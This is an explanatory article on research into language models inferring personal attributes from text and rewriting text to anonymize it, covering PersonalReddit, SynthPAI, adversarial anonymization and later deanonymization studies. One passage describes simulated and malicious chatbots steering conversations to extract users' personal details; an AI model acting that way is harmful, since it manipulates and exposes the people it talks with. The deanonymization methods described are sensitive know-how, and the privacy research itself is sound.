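# Language models as text anonymizers, and the SynthPAI dataset: two privacy papers from Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich

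## Why does removing names and places no longer make a text anonymous?

Anonymizing a text means editing it so that readers cannot trace it to the people it concerns. Hospitals and courts need to do this before they share records, and people who post under a pseudonym have reason to do it too. The standard method, entity masking, uses software to find and blank out names, places, dates and similar details. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made this method less effective because they can often infer a writer's home town or age from the remaining text. Researchers call this personal attribute inference, which means working out facts about a writer from text that may not state them.

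Much of the evidence comes from three papers that Martin Vechev co-authored with his group at ETH Zurich. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, October 2023; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024) measured how well language models infer such facts from real Reddit comments. Two follow-ups came in 2024. *Language Models Are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) used language models to rewrite comments so that the inferences fail. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024; published at NeurIPS 2024) introduced SynthPAI, a public set of invented comments for studying the problem.

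### What masking software looks for

Microsoft makes two well-known masking tools, the openly available Presidio and the commercial Azure Language Service, which covers more kinds of entity and gives the user finer control. Both combine hand-written rules with a trained entity recognizer, a program that labels stretches of text as a person, a town, an organisation and so on. The software lists these stretches, or spans, and replaces each with asterisks or a tag, without working out what a reader could conclude from the remaining words.

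In one of the group's examples, a commenter finds "this left shark thing" hilarious and recalls walking over to see it live after final exams. The comment contains no place name, so a masking tool has no location to remove. But the left shark was a dancer in a shark costume at the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona. Anyone who knows that can guess that the writer lived in Glendale, and the exams suggest that the writer was a student.

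### The 2023 experiment

People have always been able to make such inferences, but slowly. To test how well a language model does it and how much it costs, Staab and colleagues built PersonalReddit, a set of 520 randomly sampled Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They took comments only from 381 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) where users were likely to reveal personal information, so the set is probably richer in clues than Reddit as a whole. Two of the researchers read the profiles and recorded what they could establish about eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, occupation, education, income and relationship status. They gave each label two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how certain they were and one for how hard it was to extract. The group has never published the set because the comments belong to real people.

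The labels are the researchers' own readings, and nobody checked them with the Reddit users, so accuracy here means agreement with a careful human reader who could also see the subreddit names and search the web. To test the labels, the team labelled about a quarter of the set a second time. The two sets of labels agreed on 222 of 246 attributes, and most of the mismatches were close, such as Boston and Massachusetts.

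The attack used a fixed prompt and models with no special training for the task. In the prompt, the researchers told the model to act as an expert investigator in a guessing game, gave it one user's comments with their dates, and asked it to reason step by step and offer three guesses for each attribute. They left out which forum each comment came from. Of the nine models tested, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most accurate. Its first guess was right for 85.5% of the 1,066 labels that the researchers had been at least "quite certain" of, and one of its three guesses was right for 95.2%. Within Meta's Llama 2 family, accuracy rose with model size, from 51% for the smallest to 66% for the largest.

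| Attribute | Form of the answer | Labels tested | GPT-4, first guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | two options | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | free text | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | four options | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | free text | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age | number or range | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | free text | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | six levels | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | five bands | 40 | 62.5% |

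The overall figure slightly overstates the model's ability. More than a quarter of the labels are for sex, which has only two options, and the average over the other seven attributes is about 81%. An age guess also counted as correct if it was within five years. The location result is more striking because the model had to name the place without a list to choose from.

GPT-4 might have seen these comments in training, so the team tested for memorization, in which a model repeats text from its training data. They gave models the opening of each of the 720 longest comments and asked for the rest. Apart from a few well-known jokes, web addresses and similar stock text, the models could not supply it. Most earlier privacy research on language models dealt with memorization, but inference is the wider danger because it works on any text someone gives the model.

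Language models make it more practical to infer personal details from text because they are much faster and cheaper than people. Two people spent a week labelling PersonalReddit, working about eight hours a day for a total of 112 hours. GPT-4 processed the same profiles in about 27.5 minutes for about $20. At $20 an hour, the human work would have cost around $2,250, so the paper claims a 240-fold saving in time and a 100-fold saving in money. The time saving is partly due to running eight requests at once. A single profile took GPT-4 between 5 and 20 seconds, compared with a few minutes for a person. These figures are from 2023, and by the time the team revised the paper, OpenAI had announced a version of GPT-4 at a third of the price.

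Software could profile authors before language models existed, but it needed labelled examples for every attribute and every kind of text. Entrants in the 2018 PAN competition, a yearly text forensics contest, had to tell men from women by their tweets, and the best system on English text reached 82.2% after training on 3,000 labelled profiles. By 2023, profilers no longer needed to collect such examples. GPT-4 reached 90.2% with none, though on a different sample of the contest's data, so the two scores are only roughly comparable.

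### What masking did to the attack

Staab and colleagues then ran every comment through Azure and repeated the attack. They set the tool to blank out people, kinds of people ("husband"), places, organisations, events, dates, ages, sums of money and other numbers, even when its confidence was as low as 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Azure had no category for sex, education or relationship status, so the test covered the other five attributes.

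GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55% when the tool removed every place name it could detect. Across all five attributes, accuracy fell from about 81% to 54%, calculated from the published figures. The researchers also split the results by the difficulty ratings from the labelling, and found that how much masking helps depends on how the writer revealed the fact.

| Difficulty | What a human reader needed | Labels | Original text | After masking |
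| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | to read a plain statement ("I am 19 years old") | 187 | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | a simple step (the writer was six at the 1969 moon landing) | 174 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | more thought (the writer was in first grade at the moon landing) | 95 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | a web search (the name of a local drink) | 38 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 | a web search and a good deal of effort (a street corner in an unnamed city) | 13 | 69.2% | 61.5% |

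Masking nearly halved the model's accuracy where the writer had stated the fact outright. It reduced accuracy much less where the fact was only implied, and the model guessed more accurately from masked comments at levels 2 and 3 than from those at level 1. Level 4 is an exception, probably because those cases depend on a single searchable name, which the tool can detect. The level 5 result is weak evidence because there are only 13 labels and the whole drop is a difference of one guess.

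Another defence would be for the models to refuse these prompts, but in 2023 they rarely did. Meta's models refused none, Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's refused 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals were for comments about subjects like domestic violence, which may have triggered a different filter.

The paper also looked at chatbots that steer a conversation so that the user gives clues away, a threat that masking old posts can't address. The team simulated this with GPT-4 playing both the chatbot and the user, and the chatbot guessed location, age and sex correctly 59.2% of the time. King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) describes a study in which malicious chatbots got real users to reveal up to 12.5 times more personal information.

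### Why the law cares about indirect clues

Masking tools mostly target information that directly identifies a person, but legal definitions are broader. The GDPR, the European Union's main data protection law, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The US Department of Labor's definition of personally identifiable information covers anything from which someone could reasonably infer an identity, "by either direct or indirect means". A town or an income band can meet either definition if it helps to single someone out when combined with other facts. A few facts are often enough. Staab and colleagues cite a 2002 finding by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney that location, gender and date of birth can pick out about half of the US population. An attacker could look for a match between inferred attributes and a public source such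 as a voter roll. Linking a text to a named person in this way is called re-identification, a further step that the 2023 experiment did not attempt.

In late 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the EU's definition of personal data. Information would fall outside the law for any holder without means "reasonably likely to be used to identify" the person, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) explained. The member states want to keep the existing definition and agreed in October 2026 to take that position into negotiations, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Draft guidelines that the EU's data protection board published in July 2026 still lean towards a relative view. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that under the draft, one dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another,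 depending on what each can realistically do with it. On that view a cheap and capable language model would seem to matter legally, since it adds to what almost any holder can realistically do.

### Counting the attacker's correct guesses

If a text can lose every name and still give its writer away, then counting the removed names is a poor test of an anonymizer. Yet that is roughly how researchers had been scoring them. Under the older, span-based approach, people first mark the revealing passages in a text, and the score, called recall, is the share of the marked words that the software hides:

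recall = marked words hidden ÷ all marked words

In the 2024 anonymizer paper, Staab and colleagues illustrate the problem with a made-up comment. Its writer says "I was 9" when the first iPhone came out and "Now I am 25", and either passage reveals the writer's age. If the software catches only one of them, its recall is about one half, but the age is still exposed.

Hiding only one of the two passages does not conceal the writer's age. If the software hides the first passage, the number 25 is still visible. If it hides the second, the reader can calculate the age. The first iPhone went on sale in 2007, so a 9-year-old at the time was born in about 1998 and would be about 25 when writing a comment dated 2023. The group's attack prompt supplies the date of each comment, and its scoring would accept an answer that is several years off. A measure that counts hidden words does not capture the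 fact that either clue is enough on its own.

The researchers' alternative is to attack the text and see what happens. They hand the anonymized version to a strong language model, the attacker model, ask it for the writer's attributes, and compare its guesses with the labels:

attacker accuracy = attributes guessed correctly ÷ attributes labelled

A lower score is better for the writer. The half-masked iPhone comment counts as a failure under this measure because the attacker model still infers the age correctly. The measure works for free rewriting as well as masking, since it doesn't depend on which words changed. It also saves researchers the slow work of marking passages by hand, because they need to know only the facts the text should conceal. And it is closer to the American legal wording, which concerns what someone could reasonably infer.

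Staab and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that the score depends on how capable the attacker is. They used GPT-4 for their main results because it was the strongest model in their 2023 tests. A more capable model, or someone with background knowledge about the writer, may still infer personal details from a text where GPT-4 fails, and the method offers no guarantee against either. The score is also unlikely to reach zero, because an attacker that always guesses a sex will be right about half the time on a balanced set of writers, even if the text contains no clue.

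## How does the language-model anonymizer work, and is it better than standard tools?

A language model that can infer where a writer lives can usually also explain which words led to that inference. Staab and colleagues used this ability in a method they call adversarial anonymization. In each round, an attacker model infers what it can about the writer, and an anonymizer model then rewrites the text to block those inferences.

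### The loop

The process starts with a text, t_0, and a list of attributes to hide, such as age or location. In round i, the attacker model reads the current text, t_i, and produces a set of inferences, A_i. The anonymizer reads both and returns a new text:

t_(i+1) = M_anon(t_i, A_i)

The loop stops when the attacker can no longer infer any attribute on the list (A_i is empty) or after a fixed number of rounds. The researchers ran up to five rounds. Neither model sees earlier versions of the text, so the attacker has only the information a stranger would have. In the main tests, one language model served as both attacker and anonymizer, with a different prompt for each role.

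The attacker's prompt is almost the same as in the 2023 experiment, except that the model also rates its certainty from 1 (a guess based only on bias) to 5 (clear evidence in the text). The model must give three guesses even when the clues are weak, so an automatic stopping rule needs a certainty threshold. The researchers suggest stopping once certainty falls to 2 or below, which happened for about half of GPT-4's guesses after a single round. People who anonymize their own comments could also stop when they see that the guesses are wrong.

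The researchers prompted the anonymizer to change as little as possible, and to generalize details but never invent them. For example, it may change "my husband and I" to "my partner and I" or to "I", but not to "my wife and I". The rewritten comment is less specific but should still be true.

### A worked example

In one of the group's synthetic comments, a writer from Auckland praises the local seafood chowder. The comment never mentions Auckland or New Zealand, but several words point there. The table compares what happened to those words after one round of rewriting with GPT-4 and after Azure's masking.

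| Original wording | GPT-4's rewrite | Azure's masking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "mate" | "friend" | unchanged |
| lobsters in "Maine" | "famous seafood dishes" | "Maine" masked |
| "kaimoana" (Māori for seafood) | "local seafood" | masked |
| "green-lipped mussels or snapper" | "seafood specialties" | unchanged |
| "down this end of the world" | "in these parts" | unchanged |
| "pub" | unchanged | masked |

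The attacker guessed New Zealand, then Auckland, then Wellington from the original text. It made the same three guesses after Azure's masking because the text still mentioned green-lipped mussels, which are native to New Zealand, and being "down this end of the world". It also worked out two of the masked words, "pub" and "Maine". GPT-4's rewrite left little except a pub and wet weather, and the attacker guessed coastal towns in Ireland, the UK and the Pacific Northwest.

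Some comments need more than one round. In another synthetic example, a 45-year-old remembered high school in Texas in the late 1980s, and the attacker first guessed that the writer was 43. The first rewrite removed Texas, the decade and a reference to Madonna, and the guess fell to 38. The second removed the Spice Girls and big hair but left neon windbreakers and shoulder pads, and the guess rose to 42, close enough to count as correct. The third removed the clothes, and the guess dropped to 28.

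### The main test

Staab and colleagues ran the main test on the 426 PersonalReddit profiles no longer than about 700 words, using 772 labels that the human labellers had been reasonably sure of. They tried 13 language models in the study and compared the rewriting with Azure and other existing tools.

As the attacker, GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the attributes correctly from the original comments and 66.3% after Azure's masking. When GPT-4 also rewrote the comments, the attacker's accuracy fell to about 45% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. Five rounds of rewriting reduced accuracy by more than twice as much as masking did. GPT-4 rated many of the remaining correct guesses as having little basis in the text.

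The overall comparison is somewhat unfair to Azure, because Azure has no category for three attributes that make up just over half of the labels (454 of 863, before the team dropped the less certain ones). This probably explains why accuracy after masking was higher than in the 2023 test, which left those attributes out. But rewriting with GPT-4 also gave better protection than Azure on the attributes that Azure does cover, so the missing categories don't explain the whole gap.

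Another concern is that GPT-4 judged how well its own rewrites of the comments worked, so the team repeated the attack on them with other models. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus produced similar results for the first four rounds. In the fifth, GPT-4 overestimated the protection by about 4%. Weaker attackers found much less personal information, so testing with only a weak attacker would have overstated the anonymizer's protection.

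Simply rewording the comments did not work nearly as well. Dipper, a model built to paraphrase text, reduced attacker accuracy only slightly and greatly reduced utility. The researchers also tested a system that Yao Dou and colleagues trained in 2023 to find statements people make about themselves and replace them with vaguer ones. It kept more utility than Azure but gave away more information, because its replacements were more informative than Azure's asterisks.

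### How the researchers scored utility

An anonymizer could get a perfect privacy score by deleting everything, so the researchers also measured how much of the text's value survived. Their utility score is the average of three scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

utility = (readability + meaning + word overlap) ÷ 3

GPT-4 supplied the first two by comparing the anonymized text with the original and rating it from 1 to 10. For word overlap, the team used ROUGE-1, a standard measure of how many words two texts share. Azure's masked comments scored 0.76. GPT-4's rewrites scored higher even after five rounds, although each extra round reduced their utility somewhat.

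The result depends on how much weight word overlap gets. Azure changes fewer words, so it does better on that part of the score, while rewriting does better on the other two. In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave word overlap two thirds of the weight instead of one third. In their tests on SynthPAI, adversarial anonymization hid more than Azure but had lower utility (0.72 against 0.81), even though its text scored 0.99 for readability and Azure's only 0.29. Word overlap seems a poor guide for forum posts, because a comment can keep most of its words and still be hard to read if asterisks cover the important ones.

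### Does the attacker's feedback help?

To test whether the attacker was necessary, the team had GPT-4 rewrite the text repeatedly with otherwise the same instructions, but without giving it the attacker's inferences. Two rounds with this feedback gave better privacy and utility than five rounds without it. After five rounds each, attacker accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower with feedback.

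Feedback also improved privacy with GPT-3.5 and Yi-34B, an open model. GPT-3.5 lost somewhat more utility with feedback than without it, which makes sense because it changed more of the text. The feedback seems to help mainly by directing the anonymizer to clues it would otherwise miss.

Larger models anonymized text better. The researchers tested five sizes of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, from 4 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each balanced privacy and utility better than the next smaller one. GPT-4 did best overall, and Llama 3.1 70B came close. But a more capable model can edit more heavily at first. After one round, GPT-4's rewrites had lower utility than Yi-34B's because GPT-4 had found and removed more clues.

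Staab and colleagues find this encouraging because the progress that makes attackers more dangerous also makes anonymizers better. But people benefit only if their anonymizer keeps up with the attacker. The loop may not remove a clue that its own attacker fails to detect, so someone using an old or small model has less protection against a newer one.

### What it cost

Rewriting costs more than masking, but it was already fairly cheap in 2024. The researchers estimated that one round on a comment of about 400 characters cost less than $0.035 with GPT-4 Turbo, the version in their main test, about $0.007 with the newer GPT-4o, and about $0.0004 with the small Llama 3.1 8B. At those prices, five rounds on a thousand such comments would have cost less than $175 with GPT-4 Turbo, about $35 with GPT-4o, and about $2 with Llama.

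Using a hosted model costs money and also requires sending it the original text. People can avoid sharing the text by running an open model on their own computers. *GRASP* (2026) builds on the loop by training one small local model to do both the rewriting and the checking.

### Medical exam questions

Rewriting had less of an advantage on medical text. The team took 1,000 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical board exam questions that typically describe a patient and offer five answers. Because the patients' attributes had no human labels, the researchers used GPT-4o's inferences from the original questions as labels, keeping only those with a certainty of at least 3. They measured utility by having a separate copy of GPT-4o answer the anonymized questions. This is a more practical test than rating how well the meaning was preserved, since a question that has lost an important symptom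 is harder to answer.

GPT-4o answered 85.4% of the original questions correctly. After Azure's masking, it answered 81.5% correctly, and attacker accuracy was 64.1%. One round of rewriting with GPT-4o gave almost the same result: 81.4% of answers were correct, and attacker accuracy was 63.1%. A second round reduced attacker accuracy to 52.3%, but correct answers also fell to 77.6%.

Masking works relatively well here because the questions state personal details plainly and in a regular format, often starting with the patient's age. Some of those details also matter medically. One round of rewriting cut attacker accuracy by about half for age, location and occupation, but by only 27% for sex, which many medical conditions reveal. The researchers accept that masking can be adequate for highly structured text, and think the case for their method is strongest for online comments, where people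 reveal facts indirectly.

### What human readers thought

GPT-4's ratings of its own rewrites are weak evidence that people would want to use them, so the researchers recruited 50 people for a study through the online platform Clickworker. All were native English speakers living in one of six English-speaking countries. The study used 100 synthetic comments, each in two anonymized versions, one from Azure and one from GPT-4. The GPT-4 versions were split evenly between one, two and three rounds of rewriting. Five people rated each of the 200 versions, and nobody saw both versions of the same comment.

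Participants first saw only the anonymized text. They rated its readability from 1 to 5 and said whether it looked like a typical online post. The researchers then showed them the original and asked them to rate, also from 1 to 5, how well the new version preserved its meaning. Participants also said whether someone who wanted to join an online discussion anonymously could use the new version in place of the original. Nobody tried to infer the writer's attributes, so the study provides no evidence about privacy.

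The team converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. For its main results, it took the median of the five ratings for each text and averaged these medians across texts. It also published plain averages of the ratings, which are less favorable to GPT-4.

| Measure | Azure, from medians | GPT-4, from medians | Azure, plain average | GPT-4, plain average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readability | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
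| Meaning | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Typical online post | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Usable replacement | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.80 |

The difference is largest for the two yes-or-no questions. With five answers, the median is the majority view, so a rewrite counts as fully usable even if two of the five people reject it. About one in five answers about the GPT-4 versions was "no", so Staab and colleagues overstate the result when they write that almost all participants thought the method would let people take part in online conversations normally. GPT-4 still has a clear lead on every measure, however one calculates the scores.

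The human ratings also suggest that the automatic utility scores were not biased towards GPT-4's rewrites over Azure's masking. The GPT-4 judge gave both kinds of text higher readability scores than people did, by 0.19 for Azure's masked text and 0.11 for the rewrites.

Azure did poorly partly because of the asterisks, which are no longer the only alternative to rewriting. Microsoft's *Announcing Azure Language in Foundry Tools for deterministic, privacy-first agents* (2025) introduced an option that replaces real names and numbers with realistic invented ones, such as "Sam Johnson" for "John Doe". The resulting text would probably be easier to read than the versions in the study, but this option would not by itself remove indirect clues, such as the mussels in the Auckland comment.

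More rounds of rewriting made the comments less faithful to the originals. The median-based score for meaning was 0.79 after one round, 0.73 after two and 0.67 after three, and the usability score fell from 1.00 to 0.88. Readability stayed about the same, at 0.86, 0.90 and 0.90. Each round was scored on a different set of only about 33 texts, so small differences may be due to chance. But a separate test on PersonalReddit found a similar decline in meaning. The team used an OpenAI model to convert each comment into a list of numbers representing its content, then measured how similar the lists were before and after rewriting with Llama 3.1 70B. The median similarity was 0.93 after one round, 0.88 after two and 0.84 after three, compared with 0.23 for randomly chosen pairs of comments.

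One comment from the human study shows that a rewrite can be readable but contain little information. The original writer compares growing up in Stockholm with life in a Colorado farm town, describes winters that "freeze your face off", and complains of "constant gloomy drizzle" in Gothenburg. In GPT-4's version, growing up "in one place" was very different from "another", the cold season was "definitely noticeable", and the weather in "my current city" is "pretty consistent". The rewrite keeps the grammar, the friendly tone and the fact that the writer is an architect, but it loses the comparison between Sweden and Colorado, so another forum user would have little to reply to.

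## What can an attacker still learn from the rewritten text?

After five rounds of rewriting by GPT-4, the attacker still correctly guessed 41.6% of the attributes in the PersonalReddit comments (about 320 of 772). How serious this is depends on whether those guesses relied on the text, since an attacker can guess correctly without learning anything from it.

### Guesses with little evidence

Staab and colleagues argue that most of the remaining predictions have no proper basis in the text. By the fifth round, the attacker rated its certainty at 2 or lower for more than 80% of them. If a guess counts only when the attacker's certainty is at least 3, accuracy falls from 41.6% to 7.7%. The cutoff isn't arbitrary, because the researchers applied the same one to their own labels, but the result depends heavily on it. With a cutoff of 2, accuracy is 19%.

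One of their examples is a man's comment about a bad haircut. The attacker found nothing in the rewritten version that pointed to either sex, but correctly guessed "male" with a certainty of 1. In another, the writer defends wedding rings as a symbol of commitment, and the attacker correctly guessed "married" with a certainty of 2. The researchers think guesses like these leave the writer plausible deniability.

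The attacker model rates its own certainty, so the ratings need checking against its results. For sex, it made 216 predictions after the fifth round. It was right in all 11 cases it rated 3 or higher, so a high rating is informative. But it was also right in about 69% of the cases it rated 2 and 66% of those it rated 1. Coin flips would be right half the time, and two in three over about 200 guesses is too many to be luck.

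The simplest explanation is the base rate. If about two thirds of these writers were men, an attacker could score 66% by answering "male" every time without reading a word. That would not be surprising on Reddit, which had more male than female users at the time. The other possibility is that the model responds to tone or subject matter without reporting it as evidence. Staab and colleagues mention only a random baseline of 50%, which can't separate the two explanations. A better measure would subtract what the attacker could score without the text:

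information gained = accuracy with the text − accuracy of the best guess without it

The choice of baseline matters because sex accounts for nearly half of the guesses that are still correct after rewriting (about 150 of 320, calculated from the published figures).

Shen and colleagues ran adversarial anonymization on SynthPAI with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and published the attacker's accuracy for each attribute. Their results also suggest that base rates explain much of the accuracy that remains after anonymization.

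| Attribute | Form of the answer | Original text | After rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | short list | 94.3% | 75.6% |
| Income | short list | 74.5% | 53.9% |
| Relationship status | short list | 83.3% | 42.6% |
| Education | short list | 69.0% | 34.4% |
| Age | number or range | 38.7% | 32.5% |
| Occupation | free text | 70.7% | 12.7% |
| Location | free text | 32.8% | 0% |
| Place of birth | free text | 33.3% | 0% |

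The attacker's accuracy stayed highest when it could choose from a few options, and fell to zero when it had to name a place. Its accuracy on age barely changed, but it was poor at guessing age even from the original text.

Still, bias and evidence are hard to separate. Staab and colleagues describe a case in which a woman wrote about which shade of lipstick she liked. The anonymizer removed every mention of her sex, but the attacker guessed it from the topic. The topic is part of the text and changes the odds that the writer is a woman, so treating the guess as mere bias seems to overstate how well the anonymizer worked.

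### Countries, cities and facts that are the point of the message

The locations an attacker can still infer from the rewritten text are mostly vague. Staab and colleagues split the location labels by whether they named a country, a state or a city, and measured the attacker's accuracy on each.

| Text | Country | State | City |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After Azure's masking | 59.2% | 14.3% | 24.6% |
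| After one round of rewriting | 61.8% | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| After two rounds | 46.1% | 0% | 4.1% |
| After three rounds | 46.1% | 0% | 1.3% |

After three rounds, the attacker could name the city for only about one writer in 75, but it got the country right nearly half the time. Some of its accuracy on countries may again come from the base rate, since "United States" is a good default guess for an English-language forum. Knowing a person's country also narrows down who they are much less than knowing their city. The extra rounds clearly matter, because after one round the country was slightly easier to guess than after Azure's masking.

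A smaller group of failures came from the content of the text rather than from default guesses. The researchers read all 23 cases in which the attacker still had a certainty of 4 or 5 after three rounds. Ten concerned sex, seven relationship status, five education and one occupation. In nearly all of them, the attribute was closely tied to what the writer wanted to say. Some writers described giving birth or using a form of contraception specific to one sex. Others told recent stories about dating apps or complained about their college course load. The anonymizer had removed details such as the names of universities, but a post about choosing college courses is still obviously by a student. Staab and colleagues doubt that even a human editor could hide the attribute without losing much of the post's value.

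Shen and colleagues accept this trade-off in the design of their method, IntentAnony. It first infers what the writer is trying to do, such as share an experience or ask for advice. It then limits how much the text may reveal about each attribute, and removes mainly the clues that the message doesn't need. On SynthPAI, IntentAnony kept more of the text's utility than adversarial anonymization (0.92 against 0.72), but the attacker correctly guessed 41.0% of attributes instead of 33.4%. This balance might suit a person asking for dating advice, but probably not someone hiding from a stalker.

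### The choice of attacker

All these figures measure what one particular model could infer. Staab and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 overrated its own fifth-round rewrites by about 4% because it focused too much on passages that fitted its own, partly biased inferences. A model that both guides the rewriting and grades it is likely to miss the same clues in both roles, and an outside attacker may notice different ones.

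The error was small among the models of 2024, but the method has no formal guarantee limiting the error for a stronger attacker or one with background knowledge. The researchers point out that guarantees against every attacker have been hard to achieve even for tables, where each record has the same fields. Free text is harder because any phrase could be a clue.

### When the list of attributes is incomplete

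In the original tests, the anonymizer also knew exactly which eight attributes the attacker would look for, an advantage it might not have in practice. In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) at Imperial College London tested how much this matters. They drew 100 profiles from US census survey records, and for each one GPT-4.1 wrote a medical appointment, a chatbot conversation or a meeting transcript. The texts could reveal five indirect identifiers, such as date of birth or occupation. Where these appeared explicitly, the text also included one direct identifier, such as a phone number.

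The benchmark counts a person as re-identified if the attacker recovers a direct identifier, or if the indirect facts it guesses correctly would narrow the US population to fewer than five people. The researchers ran adversarial anonymization with GPT-4.1 and four lists of attributes to hide. The table gives the share of people the attacker could still re-identify.

| List given to the anonymizer | Facts stated plainly | Facts in unusual forms | Facts only hinted at |
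| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 15 possible attributes | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Those 15 and 10 others | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| A random five of the 15 | 44% | 64% | 22% |
| The general list used by Presidio | 56% | 84% | 26% |
| No anonymization | 100% | 98% | 32% |

Krčo and colleagues conclude that performance drops when the list is "noisy or generic". Their figures suggest that noise is the smaller problem, since adding ten unnecessary attributes did little harm. The large losses came from lists that omitted relevant attributes. This is partly by design, because the prompt tells the anonymizer to leave alone anything that isn't on the list. An explicit text contained six of the 15 possible facts, so a random list of five would cover only two of them on average.

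With the full list, adversarial anonymization beat every other tool in the benchmark. With the incomplete list, it did worse on explicit facts than Azure, which left 22% of people identifiable when facts were stated plainly and 33% when they took unusual forms. Azure achieved this partly by deleting a lot of harmless text. A single general-purpose prompt to GPT-4.1 also did better than adversarial anonymization with the incomplete list, leaving 26% and 58% of people identifiable in the same two cases.

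Small differences in these results mean little. The percentages for adversarial anonymization are all even numbers, which suggests 50 texts per cell, so the gap between 10% and 18% would be four texts. GPT-4.1 was also both anonymizer and attacker, which again raises the worry that the attacker misses the same clues as the anonymizer. The researchers tried newer GPT models as attackers, but GPT-5 often refused to guess.

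### Attackers that can search the web

GPT-4 had only the text to work from in the original tests. Newer attackers are often agents, language models that can use tools such as web search, and they can check clues against public pages until they find a name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested such an agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. The researchers knew who these users were because they had all linked to their LinkedIn profiles. After the researchers removed names, handles and other direct identifiers, the agent correctly named 226 users (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and gave no answer for the rest.

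Each profile cost between $1 and $4, far more than inferring attributes cost in 2023 but much less than paying an investigator for hours of work. Lermen and colleagues warn that the people in their sample are easier to identify than most, because people who link to their LinkedIn profiles aren't trying to hide. The cleaned profiles also kept details such as institutions and interests, many of which adversarial anonymization is meant to blur.

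*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tests adversarial anonymization against such agents. The researchers started with 1,250 interviews, published by Anthropic, in which professionals talk about how they use AI. They ran a web-searching agent on all of them and kept the 53 for which they could verify evidence of the interviewee's identity. They then anonymized these transcripts in several ways and ran three new attackers on the results.

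The study mainly tested the researchers' own method, AURA. AURA uses the adversarial anonymization loop to find risky passages, then writes several replacements for them and picks one that balances privacy and usefulness. In the adaptive versions, a web-searching agent looks for anything else that could identify the interviewee, such as a research area or a set of software tools, and AURA adds what the agent finds to the list of things to hide. The table shows how many of the 53 people were identified. The last column scores utility by how many pairings of a fact about the interviewee with a point they made could still be recovered.

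| Method | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Pairings kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entity masking (Presidio) | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| One short rewriting prompt | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Adversarial anonymization | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA with the same eight attributes (GPT-4.1) | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
| AURA, four adaptive versions | 2–4 | 6–7 | 0–3 | 69.4–76.1% |

Adversarial anonymization protected far more people than masking, although it wasn't designed for this attack. About a fifth were still identifiable, but everyone in the group had been selected for being easy to find, so the figure doesn't apply to interviewees in general. The researchers couldn't confirm identities with the participants, so the counts are based on expert judgment.

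With the same eight attributes and the same model, AURA and adversarial anonymization gave about equal protection, with averages of 10.7 and 11 identifications respectively. AURA's privacy advantage therefore seems to come from its longer, tailored list of attributes. This is consistent with the RAT-Bench results, where adversarial anonymization was good at hiding what it was instructed to hide. A person's research project is not one of the eight attributes, so the method was not instructed to hide it.

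The size of AURA's lead is uncertain. The researchers designed both the method and the test, and the agent that builds AURA's list uses the same prompt as the attackers. Versions whose lists came from a model not used in the final attacks did equally well. But with only 53 transcripts, the confidence intervals for AURA and adversarial anonymization overlap in the test against GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest attacker.

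The short rewriting prompt, which only asked a model to remove sensitive information while keeping the insight, gave almost the same protection as adversarial anonymization against two of the three attackers and preserved more information. But human raters found false information in 8 of the 16 passages they checked from the short prompt, compared with 3 of 16 from adversarial anonymization. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that adversarial anonymization's instruction never to invent details reduces false information without eliminating it.

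Li and colleagues also tested a method that does come with a formal guarantee. It uses differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of randomness to limit how much the output reveals about the original. At the strictest setting, no attacker identified anyone, but the text was gibberish and none of the pairings survived. At the loosest setting, 59.3% of the pairings survived, the attackers identified between four and 10 people, and the formal guarantee was too weak to ensure much privacy.

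### Can anonymizers keep up?

Staab and colleagues claim that as language models improve, their ability to anonymize text grows in proportion to the threat they pose as attackers. Their main evidence is that larger models anonymized text better, but the attacker in that experiment was always GPT-4. This shows that a stronger anonymizer does better against a fixed attacker. An experiment to show that the two improve in proportion would have had to strengthen the attacker along with the anonymizer.

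AURA offers some support for a weaker version of the claim, that defenders can benefit from progress if they have similar tools and know what to hide. Its adaptive versions gave the defender web search too, and two of them used Qwen models small enough to run locally, but they still held up well against newer commercial attackers.

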